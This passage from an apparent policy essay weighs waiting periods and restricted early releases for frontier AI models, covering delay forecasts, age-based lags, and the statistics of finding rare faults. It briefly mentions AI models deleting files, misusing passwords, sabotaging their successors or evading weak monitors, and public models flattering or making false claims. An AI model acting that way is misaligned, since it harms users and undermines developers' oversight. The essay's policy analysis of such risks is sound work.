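Anthropic's fourteen-day wait is half the time the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, though Anthropic can start testing before the wait begins. Unlike Wang's rule, Anthropic's rule does not stop staff from using the new model for other work, where it could still delete files or misuse passwords.

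A 14-day wait would probably slow research only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by only 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) expects the same wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Both estimates use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

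Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could compare each model with the one before, it might never have to wait, because each improvement could be too small to count as significant.

A rule based on a model's age would avoid much of the difficulty of judging whether a change is significant. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define a lag of *X* months as a requirement that a company do AI research only with models that are at least *X* months old, or no more capable than its models were *X* months ago. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, but would ideally combine the two policies.

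### Releasing to a selected group first

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI and Google limited initial access to three new models. Washenko (2026) reported the first restriction on 25 June in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, and the wider release began 14 days later. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. On 30 September, Google announced that it would give its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

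Security specialists in such a group can try a model on real defensive work and explain exactly what it did wrong, which is more than a developer learns from an ordinary user's thumbs-down. The developer knows who they are, can watch their use closely and can withdraw the model without disrupting millions of people. The group may also send enough messages to reveal rare faults. If 2,000 people each send 50 messages a day for 14 days, the total is 1.4 million. If the messages were independent, that would give a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs about twice in a million messages.

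But even a random group of 2,000 people would probably include nobody affected by a fault that occurs for only one user in 10,000, and approved customers are not chosen at random. They were selected because they seemed trustworthy and had a professional use for the model, so they are unlikely to include a lonely teenager or a person who spends weeks trying to defeat the safeguards.

A larger group of the same kind would not correct the error. In an invented example, a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 messages about work and 50 of every 100,000 from people seeking emotional support. The early users send only work messages, so staff measure a rate of 1. After the public release, a tenth of all messages are about emotional support, and the rate becomes:

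0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

The fault is almost six times as common as the trial suggested. If 1% of the trial's 1.4 million messages had been about emotional support, staff could have expected about seven cases among those 14,000 messages. They could then have estimated the fault's rate in those messages separately and given it the right weight. The trial had no such messages, so they have nothing to adjust. A developer can therefore learn more by adding a few hundred ordinary volunteers than by adding thousands more of the same professionals, provided the model is safe enough for volunteers to use.

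Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants public use to be part of the review. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he supports Amodei's waiting period but would count only days when the public could use the model, and would require at least 90 of them. He argues that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it should not trust that model to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* shares part of this concern and opposes holding back a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

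Patel is right that secrecy lets a company use models that nobody else can examine. His comparison is weaker where the danger comes from users. A company may hold a model back because strangers would ask it for help with a biological weapon, which its own engineers are much less likely to do. He replies that a monitor too weak to catch those requests would also miss a model sabotaging its successor. He may be right, but a monitor could be good at one task and poor at the other, so the company would have to test it on both.

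Patel's rule would also teach developers less about how a model behaves when doing AI research than about how it behaves in ordinary use. He accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced machine learning, so that foreign competitors could not use it to speed up their own work. Ninety days of public conversations could then expose flattery, false claims and many other faults, but would include almost no examples of the AI research that the waiting period is meant to make safe.
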